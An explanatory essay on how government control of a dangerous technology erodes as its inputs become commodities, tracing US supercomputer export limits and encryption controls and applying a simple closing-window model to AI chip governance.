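# How Control of a Technology Is Lost as Its Inputs Become Commodities

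## What makes a technology controllable and how that ends

Governments usually control a dangerous technology by restricting one of its inputs, such as a material, a machine or the knowledge of how to build it. The restriction works while the input is scarce and few firms make it, but that rarely lasts. As more firms learn to make an input, its price falls, and a rule that once covered a handful of sales has to cover millions. This happened with supercomputers and encryption, and governments now face the same prospect with the chips and software behind artificial intelligence (AI).

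In April 2000, Japan's Trade Ministry classed the PlayStation 2, a $376 games console, as a product with possible military uses. Parts of the console processed images as fast as a small supercomputer might, and officials were apparently worried about missile guidance, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Japanese law required a licence to export more than $472 worth of such goods, so anyone exporting two consoles needed one, and the penalty ran to five years in prison. The ministry then reclassified the console as a general-purpose product, according to Quang Hong of the games-industry site Gamasutra. "It is, after all, a general-purpose product," the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, explained in remarks that Widescreen Review took from the Kyodo news agency.

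That decision did not change how useful the console was as a missile part. But a licensing office can examine only so many sales. It can check who is buying a supercomputer, an expensive machine from one of a few makers, but not everyone buying a console when Sony planned to ship ten million in two years and Sega, Nintendo and Microsoft were selling or preparing rivals.

### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is an input or step that a technology requires and that few enough parties supply for governments to control it. When there are few suppliers, one government, or a few acting together, can impose rules on all of them. The dangerous use has to depend on the input, and the input has to be hard to copy, or buyers who are refused it will make their own. It should also be easy to detect, so that governments can enforce rules against trading it.

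*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for controlling AI chips on nearly the same grounds. According to the paper, training a large AI system often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power, which makes the activity visible. The chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them. Computing power is easy to measure, and a small number of firms dominate several steps of chip production.

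Dependence is the feature analysts are most likely to take for granted. Dallas observes in *Rethinking Export Controls* that they usually measure a chokepoint's strength by the controlling country's share of the world market. A high share gives leverage only if the product is part of a linear supply chain whose end product the target needs for its purpose. Otherwise the chokepoint may be what Dallas calls a "mirage", where one country dominates the market but the target can achieve its purpose another way.

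The window for control is the period when restricting a chokepoint can still keep a dangerous use out of reach. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) applies this idea to governments' ability to restrain advanced AI.

### How export controls work

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Officials consider the item, the buyer and the likely use, then approve or refuse the exporter's application. Most difficult cases involve dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Controls can also have some effect beyond the border. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies from countries of concern.

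Export controls can still serve some purposes after a technology becomes a commodity. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a study for the US Congress, distinguishes three aims. The most common is to stop a foreign buyer from getting something. A government may also want to keep its own firms out of a trade, as when the United States barred sales of voice-print analyzers to governments that jailed dissidents, or to signal disapproval. It can achieve those last two aims even if the buyer can get the product elsewhere, but it cannot achieve the first, which is the one that matters for a dangerous technology.

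Denial therefore usually takes several governments. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal and largely secret group of at most 17 Western-aligned states. From 1950 to 1994 its members agreed on what to keep from the Soviet bloc and China, and any member could veto another's exceptional sales of the most sensitive goods. Scholars credit CoCom's secrecy with some early successes, Casey notes. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 participating states by the count in NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. It names no target countries, and any member may export a listed item if it notifies the others. Its members, which include Russia, must agree unanimously on what goes on the list. In 2025 a Russian veto blocked several additions, and a growing number of states adopted those controls without waiting for the group, according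 to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Foreign availability is the existence of a comparable product from suppliers outside the controlling countries. The US export law of 1969 required the president to consider it, which the 1949 law had not. Under the current procedure, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the item must be available in fact to the country in question, come from a non-US source, be of comparable quality, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. For a country under national-security controls, "sufficient" means enough to meet its military needs. A company can start the process itself, with evidence as simple as a foreign manufacturer's catalog or a photograph.

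If the Secretary of Commerce finds that all four tests are met, the national-security control on the item is lifted, or the company gets its licence. The president can override this, but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the item's availability, which amounts to trying to rebuild the chokepoint.

### How a chokepoint erodes

An input is commoditized when it becomes cheap, standard and available from many suppliers. The simplest part of this process is that other producers start making it. Just after the Second World War, the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and the only supplier of some. Other countries rebuilt their industries in the 1950s and 1960s, and by Casey's account some American officials began to worry that controls would not work without allies. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Dallas, told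 the Senate that the United States rarely has a monopoly over a commercial technology and could not keep one for long.

Controls can create new suppliers, because a buyer who is refused has a reason to build an industry at home. In a 2007 report, the US Defense Department blamed export rules for helping to create foreign competitors in space technology, though some analysts dispute this. In a 2001 study of India's space program, which Casey cites, A. Baskaran estimated that building an industry takes fifteen to twenty years of heavy investment.

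A falling price can weaken control of a technology even if no new manufacturer enters the market. Sony alone turned the PlayStation 2 into a mass-market product. A lower price brings in smaller buyers unknown to the licensing office, and it lets an outsider with a fixed budget buy more.

The amount of input needed for a given result can also fall. Engineers may find a design that uses less material. In AI, algorithmic progress means finding better methods that reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. Such improvements can weaken a control even without smuggling, because a stock of chips that is too small for some purpose today may be large enough in three years.

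A user can also give up the controlled input and reach the same end with something that no government controls. Dallas thinks people debating Chinese responses to US export controls give this too little attention. They expect evasion, or they expect China to catch up by inventing its own version of the controlled product. Firms can also redesign their product so that it no longer needs the part, or take a different technical path to the same strategic goal. Substitution is probably the hardest kind of erosion to foresee, because the controlling country's share of the old market need not change.

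Information is especially hard to control because anyone who has a design, a program or a data file can easily copy it and still have it after passing it on, and no government can recall the copies. J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments who led a Pentagon task force on technology exports in 1976, stressed the difference between a product and the know-how to design and manufacture it. Export law covers both, but whoever receives the know-how can become a new supplier, not just the owner of one more machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar distinction within AI, where access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder to restrict than access to chips. If secrecy is the only barrier to a dangerous use, control can end with the first leak.

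### A simple model of the closing window

Some arithmetic helps to show how these trends combine. Suppose a dangerous use needs an amount $R$ of some input today, and an actor outside the controls can get a smaller amount $U$. Better methods divide the requirement by a factor $a$ each year. New suppliers and lower prices multiply the outsider's supply by a factor $g$ each year. After $t$ years the use needs $R/a^t$ and the outsider can get $U g^t$. The window closes at the time $T$ when these are equal:

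$$U g^T = \frac{R}{a^T} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln(R/U)}{\ln(a \times g)}$$

This is close to the "sufficient quantity" test in the US regulation, but it adds a date. A Stanford study of supercomputer exports compared much the same two quantities as a lower and an upper bound. The formula assumes that $a \times g$ is greater than 1, since otherwise the gap never closes.

Take an outsider who can get a thousandth of what the dangerous use needs, so that $R/U$ = 1,000.

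| Yearly fall in the requirement ($a$) | Yearly growth in outside supply ($g$) | Years until the window closes ($T$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fall) | 2 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1 (no growth) | 6.3 |

A thousandfold gap closes in about a decade if the outsider's supply doubles each year, and in under four years if the requirement also falls threefold a year. Better enforcement alone would not solve the problem, because even if governments froze the outsider's supply completely, falling requirements would close the gap in a little over six years (bottom row).

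The logarithm also limits how much a crackdown can delay the outsider. Cutting the outsider's current supply to a tenth, while leaving both yearly rates unchanged, adds 3.3 years in the slow case in the top row and only 1.3 years in the second row. Substitution and leaks don't follow these smooth curves. A good substitute reduces the requirement for the controlled input to zero, and a leaked file can give an outsider overnight everything it lacked.

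The model leaves out several factors. An actor with enough of the input may not have the skill to use it, which lengthens the window. Detection can lengthen it too, because a government that spots a large purchase or facility can do more than refuse a licence. Detection helps less as the requirement falls, since small operations are easier to hide. Control also comes in degrees. Casey points out that withholding a good which others sell may still raise the target's costs by shrinking the total supply, so a control can still hinder the target after $T$ even though it no longer prevents the dangerous use.

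The calculated date may pass and nothing happen, because nobody outside the controls wants the dangerous use enough to pay for it. Demand could also bring that date forward if refused buyers put their money into new suppliers. In that case $g$ depends partly on how strict the control is, but the model treats it as fixed.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A short window is a bigger problem when governments do not know early which technologies to restrict. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they generally do not. While a technology is young, a government can still change how it develops, but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

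*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Decades later the harms were obvious, but change was hard because cars had become entrenched, with other technologies developed around them, so that altering one meant altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by the time the harm is clear, the technology has also acquired political constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

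Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that this means keeping several options open and preferring those with low fixed costs. Croy reasonably objects that flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much of it to buy without estimating how bad the mistakes will be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge had ruled out. Croy thinks predictability is a matter of degree. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to foresee than those of a car in 1908.

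The historical record also suggests that the dilemma is not a law. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks fairly well, in part because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, may produce exhaust whose chemistry is already understood. The dangers of many export-controlled goods seem similarly easy to recognize. Japanese officials could work out why a missile's guidance system might be dangerous without decades of experience.

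Losing a chokepoint and entrenchment both make late control hard, but they involve the loss of different kinds of power. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies the power of the actors involved as the subject of one of the dilemma's three underlying assumptions, alongside time and knowledge. With an entrenched technology, the government can still reach the people it needs to regulate, but it lacks the votes or the willingness to bear the cost. That can change, as it did with cars. Countries cleaned up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road, because they could still regulate the carmakers. When a chokepoint is lost, a government may be willing to bear the cost but have no one it can regulate, because the suppliers are abroad, too numerous or no longer necessary.

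Either can happen without the other. Advanced chips are deeply entrenched, but a few firms still dominate key steps in making them. A weapon design that no economy depends on is not entrenched, but once the plans are public, no government can take them back.

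## Supercomputers, 1984–2006

Supercomputers were easy to control in the early 1980s. A few American and Japanese companies built them in small numbers and charged tens of millions of dollars for each. The machines were so large, and needed so much help from the manufacturer, that buying and running one in secret was hard. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) attributes the early success of export controls to these features. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) found few cases of a hostile country secretly acquiring and running a supercomputer during the Cold War.

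The United States already restricted the sale of nearly all computers to communist countries. When Japanese firms became serious competitors, the United States needed Japan's cooperation to keep these controls effective. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their exports of the fastest machines. They could attach conditions to a sale, such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded the computer's activity, or limits on who could use it. India's weather bureau got a Cray supercomputer in 1986 on terms that kept other Indian scientists from using it.

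### A limit that kept moving

At first the two governments used a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Officials calculated a computer's Mtops from its hardware, mainly the speed of its processors, without running a program on it.

Within two years the limit covered workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used. In early 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton to raise it because her company's workstations exceeded it. The administration wanted 2,000 Mtops, but Japan would accept only 1,500, which became the limit in February 1994.

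In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. For tier 2, which included South America and South Korea, the limit was 10,000 Mtops. Tier 3 contained Russia, China, India and Pakistan, with a limit of 2,000 Mtops for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy practically nothing. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the later increases for tier 3.

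| Date of decision | Limit (Mtops) | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
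| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

From the first row of the table to the last, the limit rose 974-fold in about ten and a half years, or by a factor of 1.9 a year. These figures are rough because the early limits defined a supercomputer for every destination, while the later ones covered only tier 3. Starting from the 1994 limit of 1,500 gives nearly the same rate, and starting from the 1996 civilian limit gives 1.7. The increases were very uneven. The tier 3 limits did not change for three and a half years after January 1996, but rose almost sevenfold in the sixteen months to January 2002.

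### The Stanford framework

Until 1995 the two governments had no agreed method for choosing the number. The US Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a study from Stanford University, which Goodman and colleagues had about three months to produce.

They argued that limiting computer exports makes sense only if three premises hold. First, some problems of great importance to national security cannot be solved, or can be solved only badly, without a fast computer. Second, some country of concern has the scientific and military means to work on such problems. Third, the computers have features that allow governments to control them. If either of the first two premises fails, the policy has no purpose. A supercomputer that can design an advanced fighter, for example, is of little benefit to a country that cannot manufacture one. If the third fails, no government can carry out the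 policy, however desirable it may be.

To test the premises, Goodman and colleagues turned them into two numbers. One is the lower bound of controllability, the performance level below which computers are too widespread for governments to control their transfer. It equals the performance of the fastest uncontrollable machine on the market or the fastest machine that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. A limit set below this bound fails, which damages the credibility of the whole system of controls.

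Deciding which machines were uncontrollable took judgment. A small computer is easier to move than one that needs liquid cooling and a special room. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands, and companies' estimates of when tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 units to several thousand. When machines are sold through dealers, no single company sees the whole route from factory to user. Price matters because many universities and corporate departments could buy a system costing under about half a million dollars on their own authority. Age also matters because owners resell old machines. Goodman and colleagues settled on a rule of thumb that mass-market systems became uncontrollable about two years after the first shipment.

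Military uses determine the upper bound. The researchers asked engineers for the least powerful computer that could do each job, a question the engineers weren't used to because they always wanted a faster one. Many jobs needed surprisingly little computing power. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 Mtops. Controls can no longer prevent jobs that need less power than the lower bound. Of the remaining jobs, the least demanding sets the upper bound, because a higher limit would release the computers needed for it.

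A government can sensibly set its limit anywhere between the two bounds. Over time the lower bound rises, like $U$ in the model of the closing window, and the computing needed for a given job falls, like $R$. New, more demanding uses can keep the gap open for a while. But if the lower bound rises above the computing needed for every use that matters, the policy has no basis, because any limit would be either unenforceable or pointless.

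### When the military uses slipped out of reach

The gap still existed in mid-1995, when Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 Mtops, about three times the legal limit then in force. They expected the bound to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found one cluster of uses above the 1995 bound at 7,000–8,000 Mtops, including acoustic sensor development, some radar imaging and infrared tracking of threats to ships. Another cluster, at 10,000–15,000 Mtops, included military weather forecasting, unmanned aircraft and the simulation of nuclear blasts.

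Their year-by-year estimates of the lower bound were 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997. If these are mid-year figures and growth was steady between them and 16,000 at the end of 1999, the bound passed 7,000 in the spring of 1997 and 8,000 that autumn, which put the radar and sensor work beyond control. It passed 10,000 in mid-1998 and 15,000 in the autumn of 1999, by which time weather forecasting and blast simulation were beyond control as well.

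These dates are probably too late. Goodman and colleagues admitted that some models might become uncontrollable after one year instead of two, and that scientists with poor hardware sometimes write better programs to compensate. They also thought the traditional reasons for the policy no longer applied, because essentially all the basic uses in nuclear weapons and codebreaking needed less computing than the limit allowed. By then, a country could get enough computing to design a nuclear weapon that would explode.

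The bound in these estimates grows by only about a third each year, far more slowly than the legal limit did. The limit grew faster partly because it began well below the bound and had to catch up. The jump to 190,000 also reflected officials' decision to treat a much larger class of machine as a mass-market product.

In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the exercise and concluded that controls were still viable "although much weaker than in the past." They had trouble finding extremely important uses that a country of concern would be likely to pursue and that a limit on computers could still severely slow down.

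### What eroded control

The main cause was the mass-market microprocessor. These chips cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only sales of personal computers and workstations could cover that cost. By the mid-1990s supercomputer companies were therefore building their machines from workstation chips. Cray's T3D, for example, used Digital Equipment Corporation's Alpha processor.

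Engineers elsewhere could buy such chips too. In 1990 Cray applied for a licence to sell India a supercomputer. The deal collapsed in 1993, by which time India had built the Param from commercially available processors and was offering it for sale. American exporters called the case "a horror story." Advocates of controls replied that the refusal had delayed India's nuclear weapons work by several years, and that no foreign competitor had gained the sale, since India had to build the machine itself. Johnston reports both views, which are compatible, since a refusal can delay a country's weapons work and also lead it to build and sell its own machines.

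But foreign rivals mattered less than the American market. By 1995, Western machines that nobody could track were faster than most of the computers Russia, China and India were making. American firms were themselves raising the lower bound of what could be controlled by selling ever more powerful computers to ordinary businesses.

Many of these computers were also easy to upgrade after the sale. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a machine with two processors for $128,000 and the same model with eighteen for $1.2 million. The owner of such a system could switch it off, add processor boards and restart it, often without changing any software. A buyer could legally import a small version and enlarge it later, and the manufacturer might never know.

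Clustering was even harder to stop. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to share one task. Every part was a common product, and some of the necessary software was free on the internet. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues gave clusters little weight in setting the lower bound, because the networks were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on work that divides into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but badly on weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange results.

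*Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, noted that people had used readily available parts to build clusters with a performance of about 70,000 Mtops, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security." Limiting the performance of each machine does not limit what a buyer can build by combining many, and present rules on AI chips face the same problem.

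Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because it lacked the manufacturer's software and people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Government agencies never agreed on how much this mattered. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine, but in 2002 the State Department held that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control.

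### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer was military or civilian, and so whether a sale needed a licence. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997.

In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained several Silicon Graphics computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. He boasted that they were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. They reportedly ran at about 4,500 Mtops, more than twice the limit for a military buyer, and Silicon Graphics had no licence. Its chief executive said the Russians had described the computers as being for environmental science. But the named customer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, was the same laboratory,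 and a directory that the Commerce Department had published for exporters in 1995 listed it as a nuclear weapons design facility.

IBM computers also reached Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. In July 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial center in the same town. A Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute and went back to the United States in November 1997.

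That month Congress tightened the rules in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters now had to notify Commerce before selling a computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country, and they needed a licence if the government objected within ten days. Commerce had to check every such machine after delivery. To raise the notification level, the president had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses such computers had and how those uses would affect national security, and then wait six months for the new level to take effect.

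The checks on exported computers accomplished less than Congress hoped. Inspectors could confirm where a computer was but usually not what it was doing. China controlled when visits took place, and by January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding there, some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need controls.

### Was "uncontrollable" ever shown?

The abstract of *Building on the Basics* says the study established as fact that governments cannot effectively control the export of certain computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) disputed this. The auditors found no empirical evidence for the claim, only vague thresholds such as "200 to several thousand" units. The study said that stopping leaks would cost too much but never estimated the cost. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer, and they offered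 none. Officials also could not explain why they had set the 1996 limit for military buyers at 2,000 Mtops when the study they relied on called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

GAO also applied the older test of foreign availability and found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, that Japan and Germany had similar controls, and that tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restriction. Commerce dismissed foreign availability as a "Cold War concept." GAO and Commerce were measuring different things. GAO was right that a few allied countries still controlled the supply, but that control does little good when their companies sell too many machines to track.

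Later events mostly supported the Stanford study. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000–4,000 Mtops, so two of them roughly matched the level that the study had forecast would be uncontrollable by 1997. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000–12,000 Mtops. GAO itself declared the control system ineffective in 2000, so its objection to the study's forecast concerns a period of about three years at most.

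The objection has some force for those years. The sale to Chelyabinsk-70 is weak evidence that nobody could have tracked such machines, because the seller was an American company and the buyer was listed in a government directory. A stricter rule might well have stopped the sale.

The increase of January 2002 was also premature. The White House justified the new limit of 190,000 Mtops by predicting that ten named manufacturers would make servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors widely available early that year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine by May. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and Commerce had not checked it with a formal study. Yet two years later, 16 to 32 ordinary desktops had a combined theoretical performance of 190,000 Mtops, which was enough for work that a cluster could handle.

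Another of GAO's complaints, that nobody had assessed what particular countries would do with faster computers, has aged better. The president's report of August 2000 discussed 22 military uses below the new limit, while a study partly funded by the Defense Department listed 172. The Energy Department did examine nuclear weapons in 1998, and its findings suggest how much such work could have added. Access to test data mattered more than computer speed. A country starting a nuclear program could manage with personal computers. China stood to gain most from faster ones, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests, and India and Pakistan could make better use of machines in the 1,000–4,000 Mtops range because they had just collected data from their own tests.

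By 2002 the limit had little left to protect. Defense Department figures showed that computers at or below 190,000 Mtops met 98 percent of the department's military computing needs.

### The end of Mtops

Mtops had also become a poor measure of performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors, so two machines with the same practical performance could fall on opposite sides of the limit. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favored ending the controls on fast computers, but he kept them because the 1997 act required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the act.

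In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a replacement called adjusted peak performance. It counts additions and multiplications on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, and is measured in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. In January 2006 the United States still had to write the measure into its regulations, and McLoughlin and Fergusson thought this might need congressional approval. Supporters of a teraflop limit argued that governments could still keep track of machines that fast because so few existed. Critics replied that the limit merely replaced one measure of speed with another.

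## Encryption, 1976–2000

The cheap processors that undermined the controls on supercomputers also undermined the controls on encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that it can be read only with the right key, which in modern systems is a long secret number. The US government wanted to keep strong encryption from foreign governments, whose messages it was intercepting, and later from criminals. This was easier when encryption required special equipment and rare knowledge.

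### A government monopoly

In 1900 clerks encrypted messages by hand, slowly and with many mistakes. Machines later took over the work, and after the Second World War almost all their buyers were armed forces and governments. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes a market in which a few companies supplied the countries that could not make their own equipment. In 2020 the Washington Post revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought one of these suppliers, Crypto AG of Switzerland, in 1970 and sold rigged machines to other governments for decades.

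Knowledge of cryptography was scarce too, and the best methods were classified. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, largely controlled information about the field in the United States until the 1970s.

Two publications ended this monopoly. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. In a public-key system, each person has two mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely, which made shopping and banking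 on the internet possible. The best-known version, RSA, works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but cannot easily recover them from the product.

The second publication was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government issued in 1977 for its own unclassified data. IBM had designed it, and NSA recommended changes. The published version had a 56-bit key, while IBM's original had a 128-bit key. The shorter key made DES weaker, although other changes seem to have strengthened it against an attack that few people outside the agency knew about. Banks and manufacturers now had a complete, officially approved specification for encryption. By 1986 NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

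NSA tried to slow the spread of cryptographic knowledge. One of its employees, acting unofficially, warned a professional society that a talk by Hellman's group could break export law, but the talk went ahead. The agency also obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at Wisconsin, and then had to accept the order's removal. It hoped that an expert committee would recommend legal limits on research, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily submit papers for review. From 1980 some did so, and the agency asked for very few changes.

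### Encryption as a munition

The government still controlled what companies could sell abroad. Encryption was on the Munitions List alongside weapons, so an exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, whom a software company selling through dealers often did not know. The law on munitions also did not take into account whether buyers could get similar products from foreign suppliers.

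Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength, although a bank moving a billion dollars needs the same protection as a general sending a top-secret message. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the company RSA Data Security agreed that products using approved methods and keys of 40 bits or fewer would get quick export approval.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of an eavesdropper who tries them one by one. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, times as many possible keys. The user hardly notices the difference. The table shows how long trying every key would take on a code-breaking machine that tests 88 billion keys a second, the speed of one built in 1998.

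| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Where the length appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12.5 seconds | Exported software under the 1992 deal |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9.5 days | DES |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.6 years | International limit for mass-market products, 1998 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 trillion trillion | 435,000 years | Clipper chip |
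| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> years | PGP |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys. These figures apply to systems in which both sides use the same key. Public keys need to be much longer because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility.

### Breaking the permitted codes

The 40-bit limit made sense only while NSA could break such keys and most other people could not. Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 one personal computer could already break one in about a month. Their estimate seems optimistic, at least for the cipher in the export version of Netscape's web browser. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute Inria, used about 120 workstations and two parallel computers to find one of that cipher's keys in eight days. Netscape estimated that the computing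 cost about $10,000 and pointed out that the American version used 128-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key for a different cipher in three and a half hours.

DES lasted only a little longer. Volunteers linked by the internet broke 56-bit keys in contests run by RSA, and O'Reilly, a technical publisher, reported that the teams had up to 22,000 members and more than 50,000 processors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then built a dedicated machine in less than a year for under $250,000. EFF reported that in July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. At that speed it had tested only about a quarter of the possible keys, so the group was somewhat lucky. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers tested more than 240 billion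 keys a second and took nearly 23 hours to find a key, EFF (1999) reported.

These demonstrations embarrassed the government, which still recommended DES. They also showed that a fixed limit on key length leaves permitted encryption weaker over time, even if nobody breaks the rules. Faster computers made the permitted products useless against ordinary thieves. Officials had to raise the limit on encryption because the permitted codes had become too easy to break, whereas they had to raise the limit on supercomputers because the forbidden machines had become common.

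### PGP and the Clipper chip

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, combined several published methods in an email program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Someone posted it on the internet in 1991, and it spread around the world. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation. Reinhold (1999), in *Strong Cryptography*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests that they could not establish who had exported the program. Diffie and Landau point instead to a book in which MIT Press had printed PGP's source code in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government had let the book go abroad, so prosecuting Zimmermann for putting the same text on a network would have looked odd.

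By then the Clinton administration had tried to replace the limit on encryption strength with guaranteed government access. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which used a classified 80-bit encryption method devised by NSA. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key and release the parts to police with legal authority to listen. Clipper phones would be exportable, and their encryption would be much harder than DES for anyone else to break.

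Almost all the written comments on the proposal opposed it. The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994 anyway, and AT&T put the chip in its phone, but few people bought the phone. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held. Even American agencies disliked escrow. According to an internal government memo quoted by Reinhold, police radios with escrow features cost more and sometimes cut out for as long as ten seconds.

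Key escrow could have preserved government access no matter how long keys became, but only if people chose products with a deliberate opening over products without one. PGP was already free, and its methods were in textbooks.

### How the controls ended

In 1996 a National Research Council panel advised the government to loosen the controls and make DES products easy to export. Many critics had expected the panel to support the administration, since it included many former officials and thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances. That year the president moved most encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department, but the State Department staff who handled encryption moved too, so the change was smaller than it looked. For 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for escrow. The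 government dropped that condition in September 1998, two months after EFF had broken DES in 56 hours, but by then customers expected 128 bits.

The courts were meanwhile considering whether the government could control source code at all. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program on the internet and refused to apply for a licence. He argued that source code is speech, and that making him get permission first was a prior restraint, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. The government claimed the power to control code in electronic form, but never code printed on paper. A federal district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996, as did a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. They never did, because new export rules let the government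 argue that the dispute was over, and the case did not reach the Supreme Court.

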